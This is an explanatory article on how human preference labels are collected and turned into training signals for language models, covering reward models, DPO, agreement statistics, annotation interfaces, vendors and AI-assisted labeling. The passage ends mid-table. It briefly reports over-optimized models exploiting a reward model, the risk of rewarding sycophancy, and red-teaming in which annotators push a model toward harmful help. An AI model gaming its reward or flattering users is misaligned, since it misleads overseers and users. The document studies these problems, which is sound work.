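# Human labeling tasks and feedback protocols for training language models on subjective preferences

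## How a human judgment becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of what it writes. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. This makes it fluent, but a fluent continuation of a question can be another question, a wrong answer or an insult. For some tasks, a program can check the answer. Developers have no program or formula for judging a summary or a piece of advice, but they can find people to compare two attempts and pick the better one. In RLHF, developers recruit people, called annotators or labelers, to make these choices. They then fit a statistical model to the choices and train the language model to write text that the statistical model scores highly.

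The basic unit of data is a comparison, in which a person judges which of two or more responses to the same prompt (the text the model responds to) is best.

### From a prompt to an updated model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man writes that he has his first date tomorrow. He and the girl will cycle to the beach, and he is nervous and would like tips. One model's summary mentions the date, the beach and the question of what to bring. Another model's summary adds that this is his first date, that they will cycle, and that he is nervous and excited. Suppose an annotator reads the post and both summaries and picks the second.

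The developers keep each judgment as a triple of the post, the preferred summary, and the other summary. The triple is the same whether the annotator chose the summary for its extra detail, for its friendlier tone, or only narrowly after a minute's hesitation. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons of this kind.

They then trained a reward model, a second neural network that takes a post and a summary and outputs a single number. It started as a copy of the summarizing model with a new final layer, and training adjusted it so that preferred summaries tended to get the higher number. A reward model can score summaries no human has read, which makes the method practical because reinforcement learning needs a score for every sample the summarizing model produces, far more than annotators could judge.

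In the last step the language model writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO) shifts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring summaries become more probable. The algorithm maximizes the score minus a penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the post, $y$ the summary and $r$ the reward model's score. $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of that summary under the model in training, and $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is its probability under the model before reinforcement learning (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, training on examples that people wrote). If a summary scores 1.2 and is now 100 times as probable as it was before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ is 0.05, its net reward is $1.2 - 0.05 \times \ln 100$, or about 0.97. The subtracted term is a penalty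 that makes the model less likely to collapse onto one kind of answer and keeps its output close to the kind of text that annotators compared.

Stiennon and colleagues optimized a series of models against an early reward model, to varying degrees, and had annotators compare the resulting summaries with ones people had written. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, annotators preferred the models' summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and with the most, the reward model's scores were inversely related to annotators' preferences. A reward model approximates annotators' judgments reliably only near the data they supplied.

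### The Bradley–Terry model

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, under which every response has a hidden score and the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it in the form now standard for language models, where $\succ$ means "preferred to":

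$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Chess players know the idea from Elo ratings, a likeness that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, point out: a difference in points estimates the chance that one player beats the other. To fit the scores, developers minimize a loss, a number that is large when the model gave a low probability to what the annotator did. With $y_w$ for the winner of a comparison and $y_l$ for the loser, the loss for one comparison is

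$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

and training reduces its average over the whole dataset.

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the fuller summary of the beach post a score of 1.2 and the plainer one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted chance that an annotator picks the fuller one is $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$, or 0.69. The loss is $-\ln 0.69 = 0.37$ if the annotator picks the fuller summary and $-\ln 0.31 = 1.17$ if the annotator picks the plainer one. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap equals the probability the model gave to the summary the annotator did not pick. Training therefore widens the gap with a gradient of size 0.31 in the first case and narrows it with one of size 0.69 in the second.

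Only the gaps between scores for responses to the same prompt affect the predicted probabilities. Adding 10 to every response's score changes none of them, so a reward of 1.2 means nothing alone, and developers set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. The size of a gap depends on how often people prefer one response to the other. If 7 of 10 annotators prefer a response, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(7/3)$, about 0.85. If 99 of 100 prefer it, the gap is $\ln 99$, about 4.6, even if each of the 99 thought it was only trivially better.

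A tired annotator can press the wrong key even on the easiest pair in the set. The plain formula doesn't account for such mistakes, because its predicted chance that someone picks the lower-scored option approaches zero as the gap in scores grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that any answer is random. In the example, this lowers the prediction from 0.69 to 0.67, and no prediction can exceed 0.95.

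Annotators can supply more than one pair at a time by ranking several responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that follows instructions. Annotators ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. These pairs are not independent. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass, meaning that it fitted its training examples at the expense of new ones. The team therefore processed all the pairs from one prompt together.

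### Two ways round reinforcement learning

PPO is expensive and temperamental, and there are simpler ways to use the same comparisons. The contribution of Rafailov and colleagues was direct preference optimization (DPO), which does without a separate reward model. The best possible language model for the penalized objective above has a known form: take the old model's probability for each response, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the old model, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Since Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the language model itself:

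$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Training on the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, with the most weight on pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. In experiments from the 2023 paper that introduced DPO, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or improved on the response quality of existing methods in summarization and single-turn dialogue.

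In best-of-n, the developer samples n responses to a prompt, scores each with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the language model's parameters. Each answer requires n samples, but a researcher can adjust the strength of optimization just by changing n. Stiennon and colleagues used this method to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Selecting by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner than selecting by reward model did, and at a substantially lower level of quality.

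### The parts of a feedback protocol

PPO, DPO and best-of-n can all start from the same record of a winner and a loser. The feedback protocol determines how that record is produced. It specifies who judges, what they see, what question they answer, which answers they may give, and how developers turn those answers into training data (called aggregation when several people judge the same item). Three of the studies above made these choices quite differently.

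| | Christiano and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Contractors with no understanding of the algorithm | Freelancers whom the researchers trained to share their standards | About 40 contractors who did well on a screening test |
| What they see | Two video clips of 1 to 2 seconds | A post and two summaries | A prompt and 4 to 9 responses |
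| The question | Which clip better fits a short description of the task | Which summary better conveys the post to someone who cannot read it | Which response better serves what the prompt's writer wanted |
| Permitted answers | First, second, equally good, cannot compare | First or second | An order from best to worst |
| Rule for use | A tie counts half for each clip; "cannot compare" drops out | Each choice gives one training pair | Each ranking gives 6 to 36 pairs |

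A change in any row can change the labels. For example, Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to prioritize helpfulness when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. An annotator who carefully followed both sets of instructions could rank the same two responses in opposite orders.

The second row also covers which model wrote the responses. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, with material current to 2026, emphasizes on-policy data, meaning judgments of responses from the model in training or a close relative of it. Models differ in their writing patterns, so comparisons of another model's responses are a weaker guide for training this one. Lambert grants that the case for on-policy data is not well documented.

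### What "good preference data" can mean

People call human feedback data good for at least four reasons: annotators agree with each other, each annotator gives the same answer when asked again, the answers measure what they are meant to measure, or training on the data improves the model. A dataset can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

Agreement is the easiest to check. It is how often two annotators give the same item the same label. Among the annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data the figure was 72.6%, give or take 1.5 points, and Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers on their own team agreed with each other 73% of the time, give or take 4. Such percentages need a baseline, since two people tossing coins over two responses would agree on half of them. Kappa supplies one:

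$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share to expect if each annotator kept the same overall habits but answered without looking at the item. Chance agreement gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. Take two annotators who judge the same 100 pairs, with the responses side by side:

| | Annotator 2 picks left | Annotator 2 picks right | Total |
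|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 picks left | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| Annotator 1 picks right | 15 | 33 | 48 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 33 = 73 pairs, so $p_o$ is 0.73. If their choices were independent, they would both pick left on 0.52 × 0.55 of the pairs and both pick right on 0.48 × 0.45, so $p_e$ is 0.502. Kappa is then (0.73 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502), or 0.46. If the same two people flag responses for harmful advice, which is rare, they might both flag 2 responses out of 100, each flag 4 that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 90. Their raw agreement is higher on this task, at 92%, but $p_e$ is 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.887, so kappa is lower, at 0.29.

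Neither number shows how the disagreement is distributed across pairs. An agreement rate of 72.6% could come from a dataset in which 45% of the pairs get a unanimous answer and the other 55% split people evenly, or from one in which every pair splits people about 84 to 16. A developer would want to treat those two datasets very differently.

Reliability is how far repeating the measurement gives the same result, for example when the same annotator meets the same pair a month later. It does not follow from agreement, or the other way round. One annotator with a settled taste for brevity and another with a settled taste for detail would each repeat their answers faithfully, and on pairs that differ mainly in length they would hardly ever agree. (Whether people hold settled preferences about most model responses at all is open to doubt.)

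Two annotators who both always pick the longer response, on the other hand, would score perfectly on agreement and reliability, but a developer would learn very little from their labels about which response was more accurate. Such labels lack validity, the extent to which a label measures what people take it to measure. Stiennon and colleagues describe earlier work on summarization in which the annotators thought the trained model's summaries were good and the researchers thought they were fairly poor. In their own work, they supervised annotators closely, with detailed instructions, a shared chat room, regular feedback on performance, and continuous monitoring. In the end, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time. This establishes validity only if the researchers' judgment is the right target, which is plausible for summaries of Reddit posts. The same team doubted that researchers'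 judgment would be an appropriate target where people disagree about what the model should do, and thought that members of affected groups should help define good behavior there. InstructGPT had a further validity problem, because its annotators had not written most of the prompts and had to guess what the writer wanted.

Annotators preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the InstructGPT data to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. To check whether the model had merely learned the tastes of its 40 contractors, Ouyang and colleagues brought in annotators who had produced none of the training data. The new annotators preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which suggests it had not, but they came from the same vendors, and the test cannot detect a blind spot that both groups share. Collecting more of the same data brings slower gains.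 In the 2020 summarization work, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8.

### How the method spread, and its place in 2026

*A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traces machine learning from human advice to the 1990s and learning from numerical rewards that people assign to the 2000s. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues made learning from human comparisons practical for deep neural networks. Their contractors compared pairs of short clips of simulated robots and Atari games, spending 3 to 5 seconds on each pair. Most tasks took between fifteen minutes and five hours of this work to teach. Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summarization in 2020. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model beat the human-written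 summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated such summaries. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to the full range of requests that customers typed into OpenAI's test interface. They trained their model on demonstrations, then trained a reward model, then used reinforcement learning, and later work started from this sequence.

Two alternatives to human comparisons have since emerged. In AI feedback, a language model judges responses in place of the annotator, sometimes against written principles. The other is automatic checking. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a correct solution can serve as the preferred response and a wrong one as the rejected response, without anyone reading either. Lambert gives a simpler example, a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A program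 can check the first letters but not whether the poem is good, so developers still have reason to buy human preferences for qualities like that.

Developers also use those preferences indirectly, to train a grader. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), researchers trained a model to write grading criteria for each research question, and rewarded it mainly when its criteria favored the report that people had preferred. With that reward alone, the criteria picked the preferred report in about 65% of held-out comparisons, more often than general criteria written by people. Adding a language model's rating of the criteria's quality and a check on their format improved accuracy only slightly. Once trained, the grader can supply rewards for as many reports as developers want to generate.

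Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI feedback in current models' training is not publicly known. Many teams new to the method skip human data because of its cost (he treats a contract of about $500,000 as a small one) and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. As of 2026, he knows of no openly released model whose developers have published both all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

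Companies with closed models disclose even less. The training section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, covers everything after pretraining in one sentence about rigorous post-training and fine-tuning, and a separate paragraph mentions that crowd workers help through "preference selection". For the older Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic had at least listed human feedback among its techniques, alongside Constitutional AI, its method of training on written principles. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Opus 5 confirms that the company uses preference data in reinforcement learning and that feedback from users, such as a thumbs-up, may enter training. It doesn't give amounts for either or explain who judged what, or how. Disclosure may be getting worse across the industry. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*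 (2025), an annual scoring of developers' openness, the average fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 in 2024. That edition also added new indicators and companies, which may explain some of the fall.

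## Building the task: prompts, responses, instructions and the screen

Researchers keep returning to two descriptions of annotation tasks from 2022. One is OpenAI's account of InstructGPT, whose instructions to annotators Lambert calls a popular example. The other is *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in which Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic describe the conversations and comparisons used to train an early relative of Claude.

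### Who writes the prompts, and who judges the answers

OpenAI had few usable prompts at first because users of the original GPT-3 seldom gave it instructions, so Ouyang and colleagues had annotators write the first batch. Some prompts were arbitrary tasks, which the annotators were asked to vary. Others gave an instruction followed by several example questions and answers, and the rest matched uses that customers had described when they joined OpenAI's waiting list. The team trained a first model on annotators' demonstrations, let customers try it in a web interface, and took most later prompts from what those customers typed.

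The team dropped customers' prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, took at most 200 from any one customer, and filtered personal information out of the training set. It also put all of each customer's prompts in either the training set or the test set, so that a model couldn't score well on the test by learning particular customers' habits. Among the prompts for the reward model, 45.6% asked the model to generate text such as a story, 12.4% asked open questions, 11.2% asked for ideas and 1.9% asked it to extract information from a passage.

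The person who writes a prompt knows what they wanted, which InstructGPT's annotators usually had to guess, but they may be a poor judge in other ways. Someone who asks a model to explain why their business plan will succeed may well prefer the response that agrees with them. Lambert credits John Schulman, one of InstructGPT's creators, with an open research question: should the person who writes the prompt also judge the responses, given the risk of rewarding sycophancy (a model's habit of flattering users or agreeing with them)? In products, the prompt's writer is the judge by default, such as when ChatGPT asks a user which of two responses is better or a website puts a thumbs-up button under each response.

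A team can also use both arrangements in one dataset. Meta did this in Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). Annotators judged responses to prompts the team had fixed in advance and to their own prompts. The fixed prompts let many people judge the same item (2,582 of the fixed prompts have at least 10 annotators), and the annotators' own prompts bring the data closer to everyday use.

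### One turn or a whole conversation

Most comparisons concern only the last response in a conversation. Annotators can instead choose a response at every turn and continue the conversation from it. A four-turn conversation then gives four comparisons, each with the preceding conversation as its prompt. Lambert warns that developers can bias the training data if they don't unroll conversations this way carefully. The approach also practically forces the prompt writer to be the judge, because the next message depends on the chosen response and waiting for a second person's judgment would hold up the conversation. The team also has to keep a live model running while annotators work.

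Choices at early turns also shape what people see later. In Community Alignment, conversations ran for two to four turns, and annotators wrote every prompt after the first. Two people who start from the same fixed prompt but prefer different responses soon have different conversations, so their judgments are directly comparable only at the first turn.

In the Anthropic interface, an annotator chatted with a model, and at each turn the screen showed two responses to choose between and a scale for the strength of the preference. Lambert also describes room for notes and a rating of the whole conversation. Bai and colleagues ran two tasks on this screen. In the helpfulness task, annotators asked for help with a text-based task, such as answering a question or editing a document, and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the red-teaming task, they tried to get the model to misbehave,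 for example by asking it to help plan a robbery, and picked the *more harmful* response. The conversation continued from that response, but for training the developers reversed the label so the less harmful response counted as preferred.

Under this arrangement, conversations in the helpfulness task tend to improve as they go on, because each one continues from the response the annotator preferred. Red-teaming conversations tend to get worse, and by their later turns the model has already gone along with something it shouldn't have. A reward model trained on red-teaming conversations learns which of two continuations of a bad conversation is less bad, but has fewer examples of a model handling a difficult request well from the start to learn from. The two tasks also sometimes favor opposite behavior, since a flat refusal will often count as the less harmful response in one and the less helpful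 response in the other. Developers set the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness by choosing how much of each kind of data to use.

### Ranking helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness

OpenAI asked each annotator to weigh helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness in a single judgment. Ouyang and colleagues define a helpful response as one that does what the user intended, a truthful one as accurate and not misleading, and a harmless one as causing no physical, psychological or social harm. Annotators put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but the team's published rule for the final evaluations was to normally prefer the more truthful and harmless response. Annotators were to choose the more helpful response only if it was much more helpful, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and answered a prompt outside high-stakes areas such as medical or legal advice, therapy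 and loan applications. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which response they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

Suppose a customer wants a paragraph about an old bridge for a walking-tour leaflet. One response is lively and complete but gets the opening year wrong by one. The other is accurate but consists of two dull sentences. The lively response wins under the training instructions, but the accurate one wins under the evaluation instructions unless the annotator thinks the lively one is *much* more helpful and only *slightly* less truthful. If the customer had asked how many tablets to take, liveliness could not make up for a wrong number.

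The rule settles the tablet case, but in the bridge case two annotators can follow it conscientiously and still disagree, because it does not define "much" and "slightly". Bai and colleagues specified less, letting annotators decide what counted as helpful or harmful. The resulting labels may be closer to what those annotators thought, but they are harder for anyone else to interpret.

### Which responses to put side by side

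An annotator can choose only among the responses on the screen. As Lambert points out, the label records which response was better than the others, and all of them may be wrong. Training can still use such a label if the chosen response is less wrong than the others.

OpenAI took most of its responses from models trained on demonstrations, and some from models that had gone through reinforcement learning. That made the judgments on-policy, though in reinforcement learning the term strictly means data from the latest version of the model. Since the model changes as it trains, a team that wants on-policy data has to keep collecting it. Lambert mentions that Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

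Pairs of responses also vary in difficulty. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, report that OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs in the 2020 summarization work and about 80% on the easiest. The easiest pairs compared a human-written summary with a rather random sample from a weak model. A team could raise its agreement rate by choosing easier pairs, but the reward model would learn little from them about fine distinctions.

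At the other extreme, responses can be so alike that annotators have nothing to disagree about. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user tells a model "I'm struggling with a loss". Some users would like a reply that draws on their faith, while others would like a secular one. Suppose the model's reply is secular 96% of the time. Only $2 \times 0.96 \times 0.04$, or about 8%, of pairs sampled independently will then include one reply of each kind. In most of the other pairs, a devout annotator and a secular one both choose between two secular replies, and they may well pick the same one because it is shorter or kinder. Their labels then agree, and no one can tell from the data that they wanted different kinds of reply.

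The Meta team measured how often this happens. They wrote 60 everyday prompts and curated three responses to each, two at opposite ends of a dimension of human values and one balanced between them. They added a Llama model's default response as a fourth option. Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions from the World Values Survey, an international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from an emphasis on security (which the survey calls "survival") to an emphasis on self-expression. About 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the five countries, each picked their favorite response to 20 of the prompts. In every country, people's choices spread widely over both dimensions.

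The team then collected free-form answers to the same prompts from 21 language models and had a GPT-4o-based judge place them on the same dimensions. The judge classified 80% to 91% of the hand-labeled responses correctly, depending on the language and dimension. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of people's scores were at or above the models' lowest score on both dimensions. When a model independently generated four responses to a prompt, at least one was traditional 15% of the time and at least one was survival-oriented 30% of the time, on average. More random sampling didn't reliably help, because it makes the choice of each token less predictable, and a model can say much the same thing in many different words.

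To get more varied responses, Zhang and colleagues had one model write all four at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." A secular response then makes another secular one less likely, so the team called the method negatively-correlated sampling. The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither kind.

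To test whether this changes what a model can learn, the team took prompts from PRISM, an earlier dataset built to capture differences between people, and gave each prompt three kinds of candidate responses: independent samples from one model, the original samples from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from one model. The AI judge chose between candidates according to one value at a time, for instance by always preferring the more traditional response. The team then tuned models on these choices with four methods, including supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and had the same judge compare the tuned models with the originals. Models tuned on independent samples, even from 21 models, won about as often as chance would predict. Those tuned on negatively correlated samples won around 70% to 90% of the time.

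That experiment shows that even a perfectly consistent preference is hard to learn from candidates that hardly differ on it. Because no person made any of the choices, it doesn't show how well a model would learn the less consistent preferences of real people. The more varied candidates are also somewhat less on-policy, since a model instructed to represent diverse values writes things it would rarely write otherwise. Community Alignment itself used both kinds of candidates, with three varied responses and one default Llama response in the first turn of each conversation.

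### Hiring, training and delivery

Anthropic's dataset, by Zhang and colleagues' count, contains 169,352 comparisons from 115 people, each prompt judged once. For Community Alignment, Meta hired through a data-labeling platform at between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. All its annotators went through a training phase, and the team checked their work with attention tests and had people audit the explanations they wrote for their choices. (Who the annotators are also affects what they prefer, which is a reason to recruit widely.)

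Most companies buy the work from a vendor. In Lambert's account, the good vendors have more demand than they can meet, and serve customers with large budgets or famous names first. The two sides agree on detailed instructions that spell out priorities and awkward cases. People who can judge mathematics or code are so scarce that customers have to book them weeks ahead, and a developer who realizes it would be better to wait for the next version of the model often can't postpone.

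The data then arrives in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a small contract. The developer uses the first batches for calibration, finding where annotators have understood the instructions differently than intended and correcting either the annotators or the instructions. A larger share of this early data is discarded than of later data. By the fourth or fifth week, the developer hopes to see the new labels improve the model. A team without a working training pipeline can't tell whether they do, and may spend the last weeks paying for judgments of responses from a model it no longer trusts. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of this data probably never contributes to a finished model.

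Calibration can also pass on the developer's quirks. If the weekly feedback trains labelers to favor bulleted lists, the model will use them heavily.

### What a change of screen does

Lambert calls interface design more of an art than a science, because few people have studied how small changes in it affect judgments. Gooding and colleagues at Google studied this with six trained annotators who had spent six months picking the best of five summaries on a plain screen. The researchers interviewed the annotators about what annoyed them, then built a new screen with more readable text and a highlighter. Clicking on a word highlighted every occurrence of it in the article and the summaries, so annotators could quickly see what a summary had kept. Annotators judged 500 documents with each screen, three people to a document.

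Average kappa fell from 0.59 to 0.46, but the highlighter was not necessarily the cause. The new screen also asked annotators to rank as many of the best summaries as they liked instead of picking one, which is harder, and they were new to it after six months of using the old screen. Over the last 100 annotations, kappa was back up to 0.52. All six annotators told the researchers that the highlighter was useful, including at least one who had never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that people feel they should praise a tool when they depend on its makers for a job. Logs of what annotators do are better evidence than their opinions of the software. In the logs, how often annotators changed their top choice before submitting was related to how well they agreed with each other.

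### Experiments that steered people toward a model of choice

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people choose as a statistical model assumes, whereas developers normally look for a model that fits the way people choose. Their task used a simple game instead of text. Participants learned the game, in which a vehicle moves around a grid, losing 1 point per move, gaining 1 for each coin and gaining 50 for reaching a goal. They then compared pairs of short paths and said which they preferred.

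A person who knows the scoring perfectly can still compare two paths in more than one way. Suppose two paths start in the same square, seven moves from the goal, and each lasts three moves. Path A leads away from the goal, picks up two coins and ends ten moves from the goal. Path B leads straight toward the goal, picks up no coins and ends four moves from it. Most RLHF methods assume that people compare the points earned on each path, called its *partial return*. The partial return is −3 + 2 = −1 for A and −3 for B, so the usual logistic formula puts the chance of choosing A at $\sigma(2)$, or 88%. Under a second theory, people compare *regret*, the points that a path gives up relative to the best possible play. Perfect play from the start earns 50 − 7 = 43 points. B is part of perfect play, so it has no regret. After path A, a player can finish with at most −1 + (50 − 10) = 39 points, so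 A's regret is 4 and the chance of choosing it is $\sigma(-4)$, or 2%.

An algorithm that assumes people judge by partial return, when they are judging by regret, will overestimate how much moving toward the goal is worth in itself. The researchers tried three ways to make people's choices match a chosen theory. In the first, they displayed each path's partial return or regret beside it, without telling people to use the number. In the second, they taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and choose by it. In the third, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about immediate outcomes or about decision-making. Each time, a control group saw the ordinary version.

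| What changed | Theory | People (changed / control) | Did choices fit the theory better? | Did the learned reward function improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on the screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Number on the screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Lessons, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Lessons, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
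| Lessons, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Lessons, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No difference | Yes |
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, perhaps by chance | Yes |

The last column shows how often an agent that followed the learned scores played nearly perfectly, which the researchers estimated by eye from graphs. Displaying the numbers is a proof of concept, since in practice developers can't show annotators a response's true score. They could, however, use lessons and wording. People who learned to calculate regret didn't keep doing so in a new game. They reported finding it harder to concentrate, so the lesson may just have tired them out. The lesson also had less room to change their choices, because people's choices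 already fitted regret rather well without it.

Rewording the question is easy, but getting the intended effect is hard. In a further experiment, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. This made it possible to distinguish regret from a third theory of how people choose, the *change in expected return*, which is how much better off the player is at the end of the path than at the start, counting points earned and prospects gained. They wrote the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage this third way of choosing, but it detectably moved people toward regret instead.

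With nine or ten people per group, the small effects in the table deserve little weight. The researchers also point out that the three theories mostly coincide when a language model gives a single response, because there is no path to judge. They expect their methods to matter more when annotators judge long, multi-step tasks. Because everyone in the experiment had learned the same scoring rules, the researchers knew the right reward function and could check whether the steering brought the learned one closer to it. This is a great advantage over experiments with text, where annotators might compare two letters of condolence with no scoring rule to check against.

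### Showing annotators an AI's answer

Annotators increasingly work with a language model's answer already on the screen. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on this practice with 410 annotators. Most of the experiment used excerpts from group discussions in New York about Covid vaccines and community health. The annotators tagged each excerpt with any of 20 themes that applied, such as trust in community organizations. Some had no help, while others saw GPT-4's tags as a plain list, a list labeled as AI-generated, or highlights on the answer buttons. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three chose it.

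Without suggestions, the majority of annotators chose 40% of the tags that GPT-4 had proposed. When they could see the suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them. When all five annotators had to agree, the overlap was 8% without suggestions and 38% with the highlighted buttons. Annotators spent 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though an extra question about whether the suggestions were useful may account for some of the difference. In the New York task, annotators who saw suggestions also reported more confidence in their answers.

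Grading GPT-4 against the assisted labels would make it look more accurate. Its F1 score was 0.47 against the majority labels from unassisted annotators and 0.79 against those from annotators who had seen its suggestions. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's tags that are right with the share of the right tags it finds. The assistance also changed what the discussions seemed to be about. The theme of basing one's vaccine decision on data appeared 4 times in the unassisted labels and 19 times in the assisted ones.

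Schroeder and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first plausible answer they see. Another explanation is that 20 themes are a lot to keep in mind, and some suggestions reminded people of tags they would have chosen anyway. The experiment can't fully separate the two, because there is no independent record of the right tags. Annotators passed simple comprehension checks equally often in all conditions, so they hadn't stopped reading. The suggestions came from models that are now old, and the task was tagging, which is quite different from choosing between two responses. Under either explanation, the rise in agreement isn't evidence of better labels, since five people who follow the same hint will agree even if the hint is bad.

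### Dividing the work between people and AI

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, divided the labeling between people and language models to build one of the largest collections of preference data. They started with 40 million pairs of responses that others had published, whose labels varied widely in quality, and ended with 26 million that they trusted enough to train reward models on. Together, fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 labels in total, which is less than half a percent of the final collection.

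In the first stage, a language model wrote notes on each pair describing the kind of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good response would need, along with a guideline for judging that pair. An annotator then read the conversation, the two responses and the notes, and gave a verdict. Annotators had to use a search engine to check factual claims, and they had a language model run any code. They could consult other AI models but couldn't leave the decision to them. The team called these verdicts "gold" labels. Language models given similar gold examples labeled many more pairs, and the team called those labels "silver".

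The reward model trained on silver labels, and the team tested it on gold ones to find out where to look next. If the reward model gave probability $p$ to the response that the gold label favored, the team fetched $k$ similar pairs for language models to label:

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The brackets mean rounding up. The team brought in eight new pairs for each gold pair that the reward model got wrong, and three for one that it got right with 70% confidence. No people took part in the second stage. The team kept a pair if the reward model's prediction matched the existing label, and otherwise used language models to decide. The team also filtered the pairs with a separate reward model trained only on gold labels.

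Liu and colleagues also had their annotators prioritize objective, uncontroversial pairs, although it would seem natural to leave those to machines and give people the matters of taste. If an annotator couldn't tell which response was better, the team discarded the pair. This keeps the dataset clean but removes the cases where people's preferences are weak or divided.

To find out what the human work contributed, the team trained reward models on differently labeled data and compared their average scores on a set of benchmarks. Filtering by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, and filtering by people raised it by 2.3. In a second experiment the same annotators worked in three ways:

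| What annotators had | Average score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and two responses only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
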